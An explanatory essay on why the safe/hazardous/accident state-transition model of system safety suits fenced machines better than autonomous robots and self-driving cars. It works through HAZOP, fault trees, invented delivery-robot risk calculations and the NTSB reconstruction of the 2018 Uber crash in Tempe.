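# Why state-transition models of system safety fit poorly to autonomous mobile systems that decide their own actions

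## What is the model of safe, hazardous and accident states?

System safety is the branch of engineering that looks for ways a machine could injure people or damage property, ideally before it is first switched on, and tries to remove them or make them rarer. Much of its reasoning uses a simple model in which a machine is always in a safe, hazardous or accident state, and particular events move it from one state to another. An engineer who knows the states and events can block some of the events and estimate how often the others will occur. The model works well for a robot behind a fence but less well for delivery robots, warehouse vehicles and self-driving cars, which move among people and choose their own actions, because those choices help determine which states are dangerous and how often the events happen. It is hard to see exactly where the problems start without describing the model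 in some detail, including its usually unstated assumptions.

### The terms

An accident is an unplanned event that causes loss, such as injury, death or damage. Barchanski, in *Development of Safe and Secure Control Software for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, adds that an accident need not be unexpected and that the loss has to reach some specified level. For example, a warehouse operator may expect a few scraped shelves a year and not count them as accidents because the damage is too small.

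A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to an accident when the surroundings are unfavourable. A cart with dead brakes, for example, is hazardous even on an empty floor. This definition closely follows that of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, which Diemert and Weber (2022) adopt in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*. *Hazard Analysis Techniques for Mobile Construction Robots* (Seward, Bradley and Margrave, 1994) instead defines a hazard as a non-standard situation that can end in an accident unless somebody takes proper corrective action. The model needs to include both the surroundings and the response, since the surroundings can turn a hazard into an accident and a good response can return the system to a safe state.

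A failure occurs when a component stops doing what its specification requires. Failures and hazards only partly overlap. Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014) point out in *Environmental Hazard Analysis* that an internal fault has no effect on safety if it changes nothing at the boundary between the machine and the outside world. A more troublesome problem is that accidents also happen while every component operates exactly as specified, as Ertle (2013), following Leveson, notes in *Safety of Autonomous Cognitive-oriented Robots*.

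Risk combines how bad an accident would be with how likely it is. Ertle, Gamrad and colleagues, in *Action Planning for Autonomous Systems with respect to Safety Aspects*, multiply severity, on a scale from 0 to 1, by probability. Barchanski combines the severity of the worst outcome, the likelihood that the hazard arises, the likelihood that it then leads to an accident, and how long it lasts. The longer a hazard lasts, the more time there is for the other conditions needed for an accident to arise. Barchanski concedes that in almost all cases nobody knows the values of these elements or the correct way to combine them. The car industry avoids part of this difficulty by sorting risks into classes.

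A barrier is a measure that stops a hazard from arising or from becoming an accident. *Safety Assurance Strategies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wardziński, 2008) uses the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's scheme, which also counts measures that only reduce the consequences. The scheme covers physical obstacles such as fences, functional barriers that block an action until a precondition is met, signs and signals, and rules that work only because people know and follow them.

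### The three states and the transitions between them

The model has three states: safe, hazardous and accident. A system can move from safe to hazardous, from hazardous to accident, or from hazardous back to safe. Seward and colleagues drew almost exactly this model for LUCIE, a computerised excavator at Lancaster University, and labelled the three transitions "failure", "improper action" and "restoration". Most safety engineering deals with restoration, since a hazard corrected in time causes only a delay.

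The model can be written as a labelled transition system, which *Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles* (2017) uses for road vehicles. It consists of a set of states Σ, a set of action labels A, and a relation Δ ⊆ Σ × A × Σ that lists the permitted moves. For the three-state model, Σ is {safe, hazardous, accident}, and Δ contains triples such as (safe, brake failure, hazardous), (hazardous, person steps into the path, accident) and (hazardous, emergency stop, safe). In the analysis, a move that is not in Δ cannot happen.

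A transition between states is internal if something inside the system triggers it, such as a component failure, and external if something in the surroundings does, such as a person stepping into the path. Seward and colleagues do not separate the two, but Wardziński (2006) does in *The Role of Situation Awareness in Assuring Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*. That paper describes a longer chain, from a safe situation to one with a potential for hazardous events, then to an adverse event with an "internal or external cause", and then to accident and loss.

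Wardziński applies the model to a death at a Japanese factory in 1981. A maintenance worker needed to reach a robot inside its fenced zone. Opening the safety gate would have cut the power, but the worker climbed over the fence and then accidentally switched the robot back on. The worker's body triggered a sensor, the control system treated it as a workpiece, and the arm crushed the worker. In the model, climbing the fence moved the system out of its safe state, and switching on the robot and triggering the sensor then led to the accident. No component failed, so the model can represent accidents without failures, provided that an analyst has thought of the events.

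Some versions of the model divide the hazardous state in two. Wardziński mentions a scheme from the European Automobile Manufacturers Association that separates "danger", in which a driver can still avoid the crash, from a state in which the crash has become unavoidable. This corrects a weakness of the three-state model, in which a car sliding on ice two metres from a pedestrian is still only "hazardous", although in practice it can no longer return to the safe state.

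The model is common in system safety, and Ertle takes it from the safety engineer Clifton Ericson. Ericson treats hazard and accident as two states of the same phenomenon and calls the step between them the "actuation" of the hazard. He says a hazard needs a source of harm, a mechanism that triggers it, and a target, which is the person or thing that could be harmed. In Ertle's example of an industrial robot, the source is the arm's kinetic energy, the mechanism is whatever brings the fast-moving arm and a worker together, and the target is the worker. Removing any one of these removes the hazard, which is why a speed limit, a cage and a sensor that stops the arm when someone enters can all serve the same purpose.

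The meanings of "internal" and "external" vary between works. *Hazard Elimination Using Backwards Reachability Techniques in Discrete and Hybrid Models* (Neogi, 2002) uses the words to separate the variables and actions private to a formal automaton from those it shares with its environment. Diemert and Weber use them for two principles that define self-adaptive software, one about how it behaves and one about how its designers divide it up. Neither usage refers to causes of accidents.

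A more consequential difference is in the meaning of "hazard". In *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues treat a hazard as a condition of the road, and an accident requires both a road hazard and a vehicle failure at the same time. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) extends this kind of model from a single operating condition to a set of them. In the three-state model, these road hazards are part of the surroundings, and the arrival of one is an external transition.

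### How analysts fill in the boxes and arrows

The three-state model can't be used to predict anything until someone specifies which conditions count as hazardous and which events lead into and out of the hazardous state. Several established methods each supply part of this specification.

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, mainly supplies the contents of the middle box. It came out of the chemical industry, and an international standard, IEC 61882, now sets out the procedure. A team takes each quantity that crosses the boundary of the system, such as a flow, a force or a signal, and combines it with a fixed list of guide words, among them "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "late". Each combination describes a deviation from what the designer intended. The team discards the implausible ones and traces the causes and consequences of the rest. Applied to the brake command of an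 imaginary cart that travels at two metres per second, the procedure might produce this:

| Guide word | Deviation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | The command never reaches the brake | The cart keeps moving |
| Late | The command arrives half a second late | The cart stops a metre too far on |
| Less | The brake grips too weakly | The stopping distance grows |
| Reverse | The command releases the brake | A parked cart rolls away |

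The procedure's strength is that it is mechanical, but only up to a point. Dogramadzi and colleagues observe that such methods classify the logical types of hazard and leave analysts to identify the actual instances from their knowledge and intuition. Seward and colleagues think the basic form of the procedure suits existing technology better than new machines.

Analysts use fault trees to identify the transitions between states and, where data exist, their rates. The analyst starts with one unwanted event at the top, such as "cart strikes person", and works out what could cause it. An AND gate means that all the events beneath it must occur together, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. The analyst keeps branching down to basic events whose probability can be estimated, then uses Boolean algebra to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that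 are enough to cause the top event. A cut set with a single member is a warning that one fault alone is enough to cause the accident.

A fault tree cannot identify which top events to worry about, which Seward and colleagues call its major failing, so they put HAZOP first. Between the two they mention failure mode analysis, which works in the opposite direction to the fault tree, from each component forward to its effects. The analysis team scores probability, seriousness and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the scores to rank the problems. This method finds only accidents that arise from failures, so it misses those that happen when a machine correctly carries out a bad specification.

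Fault trees are also difficult to quantify. Dogramadzi and colleagues, reporting on one for a search-and-rescue robot, note that failure rates exist for hardware but are much harder to find for software modules and human error. An earlier study produced a qualitative tree for a semi-autonomous robot in a restricted scenario where every basic event was foreseen. Dogramadzi and colleagues consider this hard to achieve for a fully autonomous robot.

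Backward search determines whether a design can reach a hazardous state at all. Testing forward from the start state is a poor way to find out, because software can have an enormous number of states and testers visit only a few. Neogi, working under Leveson, starts from a hypothetical hazardous state and traces back through the states that could lead to it. Neogi represents the transitions between the model's n states as an n-by-n matrix, so each step back takes one matrix operation. The search is finite because a path that never repeats a state has at most n − 1 steps.

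The search is for what Neogi calls critical states, which have a low-risk state among their immediate successors and a hazardous state somewhere among their descendants. A designer can act at a critical state by deleting the transition that leads toward the hazardous state. Neogi tried the method on a model of an aircraft altitude switch and on a European system for predicting conflicts between aircraft. The guarantee is strong, but it covers only the states and transitions in the model.

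### A fenced cart

An invented example shows how well this model can work. An automated cart carries parts around a fenced area. A sensor on the front detects obstacles, and a self-test checks the sensor continuously. If the self-test finds a fault, the cart stops and waits for a technician.

The sensor fails at a rate of 0.00001 per hour, or once in 100,000 hours. That failure is an internal transition from safe to hazardous. The self-test catches 99% of failures, and the stop that follows is the return path. It misses the other 1%, and then the cart drives on with a blind sensor. In 10% of those remaining cases a technician who has entered the area is in the path before anyone notices the fault, which is the external transition from hazardous to accident. The fault tree is a single AND gate, and the rate of accidents is the product:

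0.00001 per hour × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.00000001 per hour

That is one accident in 100 million hours. A company running a thousand such carts for 5,000 hours a year each would expect one accident in twenty years. The company could halve the accident rate by halving either the sensor's failure rate or the share of failures that the self-test misses, so it can choose whichever is cheaper.

The 10% depends on how long the hazardous state lasts, which is Barchanski's point about duration. Suppose somebody inspects the sensor at the end of every eight-hour shift and a technician crosses the cart's path about once in 76 hours. If the sensor fails right after an inspection, the chance of a crossing before the next one is 1 − e^(−8/76), or about 10%. If inspections are 40 hours apart, the chance is 1 − e^(−40/76), or about 41%. The longer interval roughly quadruples the accident rate without any change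 to the cart.

### What has to be true for the arithmetic to work

The cart is an easy case because five assumptions hold inside its fence.

The analysts have listed all the events that matter. Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly (2006), in *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using Simulation and Machine Learning*, explain that in a conventional system the analyst can count the components, suppose that one of them fails and follow the effect through to see whether a hazard results. Even there the work is laborious, and most techniques consider only one failure at a time. The fence keeps out most of what nobody thought of, so the list for the cart does not need to include children, dogs or cyclists.

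Wardziński's 2008 paper reduces a typical set of software barriers to a chain of rules of the form "if event 1 occurs, take action 1; otherwise, if event 2 occurs, take action 2", and so on. Analysts choose the events and actions during development, and these stay fixed while the machine operates. Engineers can therefore build and test each barrier almost independently of the others, which is a large practical benefit. The benefit shrinks once barriers interact, and with ten interrelated barriers Wardziński expects hundreds of combinations to analyse.

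The model assumes that the rates are stable and that the factors in the product are independent except where the analyst has specified a dependence. Buerkle and colleagues do not assume stable rates on the road, because they expect failure rates to vary with road conditions. An overlooked dependence can distort the result as much as a changing rate can. If dust from a weekly clean blinds the cart's sensor while cleaners are in its path, the 10% is far too low for failures during cleaning, and the product understates the danger.

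There is a known safe state to return to, which for the cart is standing still. *Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles* treats any state with acceptably low risk as safe, so what counts as safe depends on the chosen threshold. Wardziński also acknowledges that dividing states into safe and unsafe is a simplification, which engineers accept because it makes safety easier to demonstrate and verify. Inside the fence the simplification matters little, since a motionless cart endangers practically nobody.

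Finally, the system has a clear boundary. Barchanski notes that whether a hazard exists depends on where one draws this boundary, because the system must include the thing that suffers damage and all the conditions needed for the loss. Ertle borrows an example from a car factory. An onlooker can easily tell the robot from the screws, tools and chassis, but a completely preprogrammed robot has no environment, because the designer has written every screw and every path into the control program. The cart is close to this case, but machines that work in the open are not. Current guidance reflects this difference. In the University of York's *SACE*, on safety assurance for autonomous systems, engineers define and validate the operating domain before they identify hazardous scenarios.

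Hollnagel (2008), in *Critical Information Infrastructures*, explains more generally why such conditions suit machinery. The parts of a technical system either work or fail, the design fixes how they connect, and the whole system can in principle be described completely. Hollnagel argues that none of this holds once the system includes people and organisations, because their performance varies all the time and hardly ever fails outright. This argument concerns human variability and does not by itself show that the model also fails for machines that select their own actions.

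### Machines that select their own actions

An autonomous mobile system is a robot or vehicle that moves among people or objects and chooses its actions without moment-to-moment human control. Wardziński's similar 2008 definition is based on the ability to accomplish a given mission without human intervention. The 2006 paper adds that the system operates in an "open environment", where other vehicles and people have their own aims and nobody can guarantee that they will all follow the rules.

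A system can meet the definition of autonomy without learning. Dogramadzi and colleagues list learning as one property that an autonomous robot may have, alongside adapting to changes, planning ahead and making informed decisions. Diemert and Weber give the example of a parcel robot that drives itself along pavements in one unchanging configuration. It is autonomous, but it does not adapt its own software. The fenced cart also has no driver, but it chooses very little for itself because its designers fixed its route and its single response to trouble.

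Such a machine works in a sequence of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Older robotics uses a shorter sequence, sense-plan-act, in which the robot builds a model of the world from its sensor data, plans from it and then moves. The extra step, understanding, also appears in research on people. The human-factors engineer Mica Endsley, on whom Wardziński draws, divides a person's awareness of a situation into perceiving its elements, grasping what they mean for one's goals, and predicting what will happen next. Some designs shorten the sequence. In the reactive robots that Rodney Brooks introduced in the 1980s, sensor signals drive the motors almost directly, so the robot reacts quickly but cannot plan a route or remember a map.

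As the parcel robot approaches a driveway, its sensors return distances and an image. The software infers from these that a car is three metres ahead with its reversing lights on, and that it is probably about to cross the pavement. The robot then uses its policy, the rule for picking an action in each situation, to choose between waiting, slowing down and passing behind the car. A designer may have programmed the policy by hand or obtained it by training. The motors carry out the action, and the cycle repeats several times a second. Each time, the robot is in a new position and the driver may be reacting to it.

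## Why does it fit poorly when a machine chooses its own actions?

The parcel robot's next decision affects where it will be a minute later, and so which cars and people it will meet. Andrzej Wardziński, a software engineering researcher at Gdańsk University of Technology, worked out what this means for safety analysis in three papers between 2006 and 2008. In the 2006 paper, he argues that a vehicle in an open environment has to predict what others will do and manage with information that may be incomplete, uncertain or untrustworthy. In the two 2008 papers, he contrasts two ways of keeping such a vehicle safe.

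Traditionally, people do all the risk assessment before the vehicle moves and build the results into barriers. Wardziński's *Dynamic risk assessment in autonomous vehicles motion planning* (2008) describes this as separating a safe area from an unsafe one and keeping the vehicle out of the unsafe one. The alternative, which has its own difficulties, is for the control system to estimate the risk of each action available in the current situation and choose the least risky.

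Wardziński objects mainly to how the traditional approach makes a vehicle behave. The condition that triggers a barrier either holds or does not, which Wardziński calls a "binary view on safety", and designers tend to compensate with very wide margins. One example comes from the Urban Challenge, a driverless-vehicle competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. A study for one of the vehicles required the car to stop and wait if any other vehicle was within a defined region of road. Wardziński thinks most human drivers would find the region far too large. The rule causes little delay on a quiet road, but in dense traffic the car could wait for a long time. Wardziński expects similar trouble wherever stopping is not a safe response, and in races or military escorts, where the task itself requires some risk.

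This complaint is about performance, since a car that waits for hours at a junction does not hit anything. Wardziński concludes that barriers alone would make performance goals hard to reach, not that they would fail to prevent accidents, and grants that the traditional approach is good enough for simple autonomous systems. *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems* argues similarly about cost. It says static methods force developers into very strict worst-case assumptions, which make autonomous systems unattainable at a reasonable price.

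The claim that the three-state model also misrepresents the danger needs further arguments. There are at least five, of varying strength.

### The rates depend on the decisions

An analyst could look up the failure rate of the fenced cart's sensor, but not how often a robot will decide to take a busy corridor, because that depends on its policy, the building and the day's deliveries.

Suppose a delivery robot can reach the other end of a building by a busy corridor or a quiet route. It meets people 0.1 times a minute in the corridor and 0.02 times a minute on the quiet route. An encounter ends in contact with probability 0.01 if the robot drives fast and 0.001 if it drives slowly. All these numbers are invented.

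| Route and speed | Encounters per minute | Chance of contact per encounter | Contacts per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy, fast | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Busy, slow | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Quiet, fast | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| Quiet, slow | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.00002 |

The robot touches someone about once in 17 hours of driving in the worst case and about once in 833 hours in the best. This 50-fold difference comes entirely from the robot's choices, since the hardware and the people are the same in every row. The difference per delivery is smaller because the careful option takes longer. If the corridor takes two minutes at full speed and the quiet route takes eight minutes at low speed, the robot makes 0.002 contacts per delivery through the corridor and 0.00016 on the quiet route, a factor of 12.5.

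A person stepping into the robot's path is the standard example of an external transition. Here the robot's choice of route changes the rate of that event fivefold. The trigger is still external, but an analyst can no longer measure the event's rate in the surroundings and then hold it fixed while redesigning the robot.

The general formula makes the difficulty easier to see. Let π be the policy and s a situation. The accident rate is

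R(π) = Σ d_π(s) × e(s) × c(s, π(s)), summed over all situations s,

where d_π(s) is the share of its time that the robot spends in situation s under that policy, e(s) is the rate of encounters there, and c(s, π(s)) is the chance that an encounter ends in contact, given the action that the policy picks. The policy enters twice, through the time shares and through the chance of contact. If the robot spends 30% of its time driving fast in the corridor and 70% driving slowly on the quiet route, the rate is 0.000314 contacts per minute. If a software update meant to speed up deliveries raises the first share to 60%, the rate becomes 0.000608. It has nearly doubled, and a fault tree of the robot's components would look the same before and after.

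In *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) find this problem in the car industry's standard hazard analysis. When a person drives, analysts can use statistics on normal use to estimate how often a car gets into each situation, because the equipment under analysis does not affect those statistics. An automated driving system does affect them, since the situations it meets depend on its earlier decisions.

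Warg and colleagues warn that this can lead to a circular proof. In their example, designers tell the system that braking harder than 3 m/s² is uncomfortable for passengers, so it plans its driving in a way that very rarely requires braking much harder than 4 m/s². Hard braking is then rare only because of a comfort setting, which perhaps nobody treated as safety-critical and which somebody else may later relax. An analyst who sees only how rare hard braking is might wrongly conclude that strong brakes hardly matter for safety.

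The argument is good but limited, because component failure rates also depend on use. Brakes wear out faster on a vehicle that brakes hard, so engineers state the conditions under which a rate holds. They can do the same here, since 0.000314 is a valid rate when the policy, the building and the pattern of deliveries are fixed. Decisions therefore do have rates, but each rate applies to a particular policy in a particular place. Every change to the policy requires a new estimate, and software usually changes much more often than brakes do.

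A policy that responds to its surroundings also makes the factors in the product depend on each other. If the robot avoids the corridor at lunchtime, when the corridor is crowded, multiplying the average time it spends there by the average number of people there gives too high a figure. If most of its deliveries are lunches, the result is too low.

### What counts as hazardous depends on the next action

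Warg and colleagues also use braking to question the idea of a hazardous state. Suppose a fault limits a car's brakes to 4 m/s² on dry asphalt. With a human driver this is a hazard, because the driver expects the car to brake harder than that in an emergency. It may not be a hazard with an automated system, provided that the software that plans the driving has the correct limit and adjusts the driving style to it.

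Ignoring reaction time, a car travelling at speed v with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. With the weakened brakes, this is 50 metres from 20 metres per second and 32 metres from 16. If an obstacle comes into view 40 metres ahead, the faster car hits it and the slower one stops eight metres short. Both cars have the same fault, so whether it puts a car in a hazardous state depends on the speed the policy sets.

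The fenced cart is safe when it stands still, but for a machine that chooses its own actions, whether standing still is safe similarly depends on the surroundings and on earlier choices. Ertle and colleagues mention an automatic parking system that parks a car in a space kept clear for fire engines. The car is motionless and undamaged, and the manoeuvre succeeded by most technical standards, but the car could block a fire engine.

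A defender of the model could define hazardous states in three ways. The first is to count a state as hazardous if any available action could lead from it to an accident, but then almost every state is hazardous, since a robot in a corridor can nearly always drive into somebody. The second is to count a state as safe if at least one available action avoids an accident. This is more promising, but the state counts as safe even if the robot's policy never picks that action. The third is to judge the state by the action the policy would actually pick. This gives sensible answers, but the label then describes the state and the policy together, so a policy update can turn a safe state into a hazardous one.

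Human drivers raise the same difficulty, since weak brakes are more dangerous under a driver who speeds. But when a person drives, the analyst can leave the driver outside the system and ask only whether the equipment does what the driver expects, because the driver, as Warg and colleagues note, has the overall responsibility for safe operation. When the machine replaces the driver, the next action is chosen inside the system, and the analysis has to account for that choice, however the machine makes it.

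### Near people there is always some hazard

A designer can make a fixed industrial arm safe by keeping it away from people, with a cage if necessary. Voos and Ertle, in *Online Risk Assessment for Safe Autonomous Mobile Robots*, consider a service robot that brings medicine to a person. It has to come quite close to that person, and some service robots have to touch people to do their job. Because the robot is heavy and moves, there is always a risk that it will collide with someone and injure them. In the three-state model, the transition from safe to hazardous, which much of the analysis is meant to prevent, would happen when someone switched the robot on, and the robot would be hazardous for practically its whole working life.

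The model then omits differences that matter. A 50-kilogram robot carries about 56 joules of kinetic energy at 1.5 metres per second and about 6 joules at 0.5 metres per second, but the model classes both states as hazardous. Wardziński appeals to ordinary speech, in which people call one thing riskier than another and seldom sort things into those that need a reaction and those that do not.

Voos and Ertle themselves restore the safe state with a threshold, counting a robot as safe as long as its risk stays below an accepted level. This works well enough for deciding whether a robot may operate, but it is less help when the robot has to choose between two options on the same side of the threshold. Suppose the accepted chance of contact is 1%, somebody steps out of a doorway, and the robot can either brake, with a 2% chance of contact, or swerve, with a 20% chance. Both options exceed the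 threshold, so it does not rank them. An analyst could add more classes between safe and accident, but with enough of them the result is a scale of risk, which is what Wardziński wanted.

This is the weakest of the five arguments as a point about autonomy, because the problem comes from moving among people. A forklift with a human driver is also near some hazard whenever pedestrians are around. Autonomy makes the problem more serious only because a machine that has to choose between actions needs some way of ranking them, whereas a human driver already has one.

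### A wrong belief can cause harm when nothing has failed

In Voos and Ertle's example, a robot has to fetch a medicine that comes in a yellow box. It picks up a yellow box, drives slowly, avoids everyone and hands the box over gently, but the box contains a different medicine. The robot has acted on a wrong belief, meaning that its software wrongly recorded this as the right box. Voos and Ertle call the danger from such decisions deliberative risk and distinguish it from the physical risk of a collision. Driving more slowly reduces the physical risk but not the risk of delivering the wrong medicine.

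The robot can create a hazard without handing anything to a person. Ertle and colleagues describe a domestic robot that puts an object down on a hot cooking plate. If the object is plastic, it may burn or give off toxic vapours. Ertle later named these object interaction hazards because they arise between something the robot handles and something that happens to be nearby. In 2013, Ertle found that neither research at the time nor the relevant standards dealt with them.

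For road vehicles, at least, a standard now covers, in general terms, harm that occurs without a failure. The current edition of ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) deals with hazards that come from inadequate specification or performance. It calls for the absence of unreasonable risk from these hazards as well as from failures.

This argument is an objection to filling in the model by going through the components one at a time and asking how each could fail, not to the three states themselves. An analyst can write the triple (safe, robot picks the wrong box, hazardous) as easily as one about brake failure. A model can also give mistaken perception a rate. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* divides each situation with a road hazard according to whether the vehicle has detected the hazard, overlooked it or detected it late. For fast driving between intersections,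 the model uses a rate of 4,500 per hour for leaving the overlooked condition, so on average about 0.8 seconds pass before the vehicle either notices the hazard or has an accident.

The model's transition back to safety is harder to repair. The fenced cart's self-test caught 99% of sensor failures because a broken sensor behaves differently from a working one, and the cart could check for the difference. A robot holding the wrong yellow box would pass every self-test because nothing in its stored data indicates a problem, so nothing would trigger a correction. It would help if the software attached a low confidence to the identification and asked somebody to check the label, but this works only if confidence tends to be low when the identification is wrong, which needs separate evidence.

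### Nobody can list all the situations

Even a small wheeled robot can hurt somebody if it falls down the stairs. Ertle, Voos and Söffker (2010) use this example in *Development of Safe Autonomous Mobile Service Robots using an Active Integrated Approach* to show that hazards often depend on how the surroundings are arranged. Examining only the robot's parts would not reveal this danger. Ertle and colleagues conclude that designers can hardly foresee all the interactions between a robot and its environment. Warg and colleagues similarly call the number of situations an automated driving system could face "virtually infinite", unless its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to operate, is very limited.

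Even a narrow task can present problems that developers do not foresee. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop organised by Farrell, Luckcuck, Ferrando and Cardoso, describes a robotic arm for catching debris in orbit. Its developers wrote 20 requirements, covering, for example, where to grip and how much force to apply, and tested the system in simulation and on a physical rig. The experiments exposed gaps between requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation and what the hardware could do. These gaps appeared even though a robot in orbit does not have to deal with children or dogs. The report concludes that the assurance of autonomous systems "remains unresolved".

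In their work on action planning, Ertle and colleagues push the argument a step further. They discuss a proposal to certify autonomous systems by considering the hazards of possible future scenarios, and they note that the effort depends heavily on how complex the environment is. Then they ask why a system would need autonomous capabilities at all if somebody had analysed its environment completely. Written out, the argument seems to be this:

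1. A system needs autonomy only when its designers cannot foresee all the situations it will get into.
2. A complete hazard analysis requires its designers to foresee all those situations.
3. Therefore, if a system needs autonomy, its designers cannot complete the hazard analysis.

The argument is valid if "foresee" means the same thing in both premises, and it is not clear that it does. A warehouse operator cannot foresee which shelf the next order will come from or which aisle will be blocked when it arrives, so a robot that plans its own routes is useful. But the operator may still be able to list every kind of situation that matters for safety, such as a person in the aisle, a fallen pallet or a blocked fire exit. The hazard analysis needs only the kinds of situation, so the conclusion does not follow if the operator can list them all.

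Ertle and colleagues propose a remedy that depends on this distinction. They want to give the robot general safety principles, for example that plastic near a strong heat source is dangerous, which should hold in situations nobody has thought of. This can work only if designers can identify many of the kinds of danger in advance, and Ertle and colleagues accept that the completeness of this knowledge is a key problem.

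They also claim that, strictly speaking, an autonomous system has neither a definable environment nor a predefined set of functions. This is plausible for a household robot that learns new tasks in a stranger's kitchen, but it seems too strong for a parcel robot with a fixed policy and a map of its twelve streets. So the argument from unlisted situations is serious, but how serious depends on where the machine operates, and a company can weaken it by restricting that area.

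### Could a richer set of states solve the problem?

A defender of state transitions can answer all five arguments at once, because the definition of a labelled transition system doesn't limit it to three states. Each state can record the machine's position, speed, goal and stored beliefs, its software version, and the positions and movements of everyone nearby. Taking the busy corridor is then an ordinary transition. Holding the wrong yellow box is a different state from holding the right one, and having weak brakes at 20 metres per second is a different state from having them at 16. An analyst can describe any behaviour this way, as long as the state includes everything that affects what happens next.

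This reply is correct. Markov decision processes, which attach a choice of actions to every state, apply the idea in practice, and even the critics rely on it. Ertle and colleagues represent the world as a series of situations, with operators that turn one situation into the next, and put the possible moves into a matrix of transition probabilities. The five arguments can therefore show that three states with fixed rates are too few and that a model with enough states is hard to work with, but not that transitions are the wrong way to describe autonomous machines.

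Part of the difficulty is the number of states and transitions. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* describes driving with only three attributes: whether the car is at an intersection or between intersections, whether it is going faster than 15 metres per second, and whether it has to brake for a hazard. With two values each, these give eight main states and 8 × 7 = 56 possible transitions between them. A fourth such attribute would raise the totals to 16 states and 240 transitions. Ten attributes would give 1,024 states and 1,047,552 transitions, and would still describe little of what is on a street. These counts overstate the work, because many transitions are physically impossible and modellers can often avoid writing out the whole table.

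The model also requires a known rate for every transition. The rates between the eight states come from recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads. The recordings contain 2,870 instances of one common transition, from fast driving between intersections to braking for a hazard, but only two of the same change inside an intersection. The model assumes exponentially distributed waiting times, so the relative error of a rate estimated from n instances is roughly 1/√n, or about 2% for the first rate and 71% for the second. A car manufacturer with a large fleet could collect enough data to fix this.

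The recordings also reflect the drivers' choices, and recording more people driving would not fix this. The model treats road hazards as external to the vehicle and identifies them in the recordings by a deceleration of at least 2 m/s². But how often a driver has to brake that hard depends partly on how closely the driver follows the car in front. An automated car that left larger gaps would presumably enter the braking states less often, and one that left smaller gaps more often. As in the delivery robot's three-state model, the rates depend on the machine's own choices, so they carry over to an automated car only to the extent that it drives like the people in the recordings.

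A manufacturer could record its own automated vehicles instead, but such a model is meant to give people confidence in a vehicle before it has driven very far. Early recordings would be short, and every significant change to the policy would cast doubt on the older ones. Ertle and colleagues avoid needing this data by treating every allowed action in a situation as equally likely, so their matrix doesn't depend on how often the robot chooses each action. This is a reasonable way to find out which hazardous situations the robot could reach, but the probabilities don't describe a robot that chooses some actions more often than others.

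A large model also loses some of what made the small one useful. An engineer could draw the fenced cart's three states and see which transition to block. With a million states, somebody has to decide which ones are hazardous, probably by writing a rule that a computer applies, and the machine's safety then depends on that rule being right. Ertle, Voos and Söffker nevertheless want designers to keep the established methods and add checks that run while the robot operates.

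## What do accidents with self-driving vehicles show?

Investigators have reconstructed two accidents with self-driving cars in enough detail to compare them with the three-state model moment by moment. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. Investigators found no broken sensor, computer or brake that explained what the car did in either case.

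### Tempe, March 2018

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the Tempe crash from the car's own records. The car was a Volvo running Uber's automated driving software, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. Shortly before 10 p.m., it was travelling at about 45 mph (20 metres per second) when a woman pushing a bicycle crossed the road away from any crosswalk. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

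| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
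| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how the design produced this sequence. The software predicted where an object would go from its type and its earlier positions. Whenever the type changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, which were the evidence that the woman was walking across the road. It generally assumed that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that "other" objects would stay where they were.

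The software planned to steer around the woman 1.5 seconds before impact, but at 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked. Avoiding her now required braking harder than 7 m/s², the most that Uber allowed. Uber had programmed the software to delay braking for one second in such emergencies, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. The software did not warn the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, the software still could not prevent the collision within its limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to reduce the force of an impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

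The operator had looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Phone records showed that the operator was streaming a television show. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to react.

The three-state model describes much of this crash. The car was already hazardous before the woman stepped into the road, because its software could not reliably predict somebody crossing there and its human operator was watching a phone. Her crossing was the external transition to the accident. The transition back to safety was missing because Uber relied on the operator to provide it. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber switched this off whenever the automated driving software was in control, since the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between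 their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. In these simulations, its system avoided her 17 times and slowed the car to below 10 mph the other three times.

Multiplying the rate of software errors by the share that the operator misses is less reliable here than the same calculation for the fenced cart's sensor and self-test. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing a machine's failures when those failures are rare. Suppose the software's dangerous errors fall from one in 100 hours to one in 1,000, and the operator, now used to a reliable car, misses 25% of them instead of 5%. The accident rate falls only by half, even though errors are ten times rarer.

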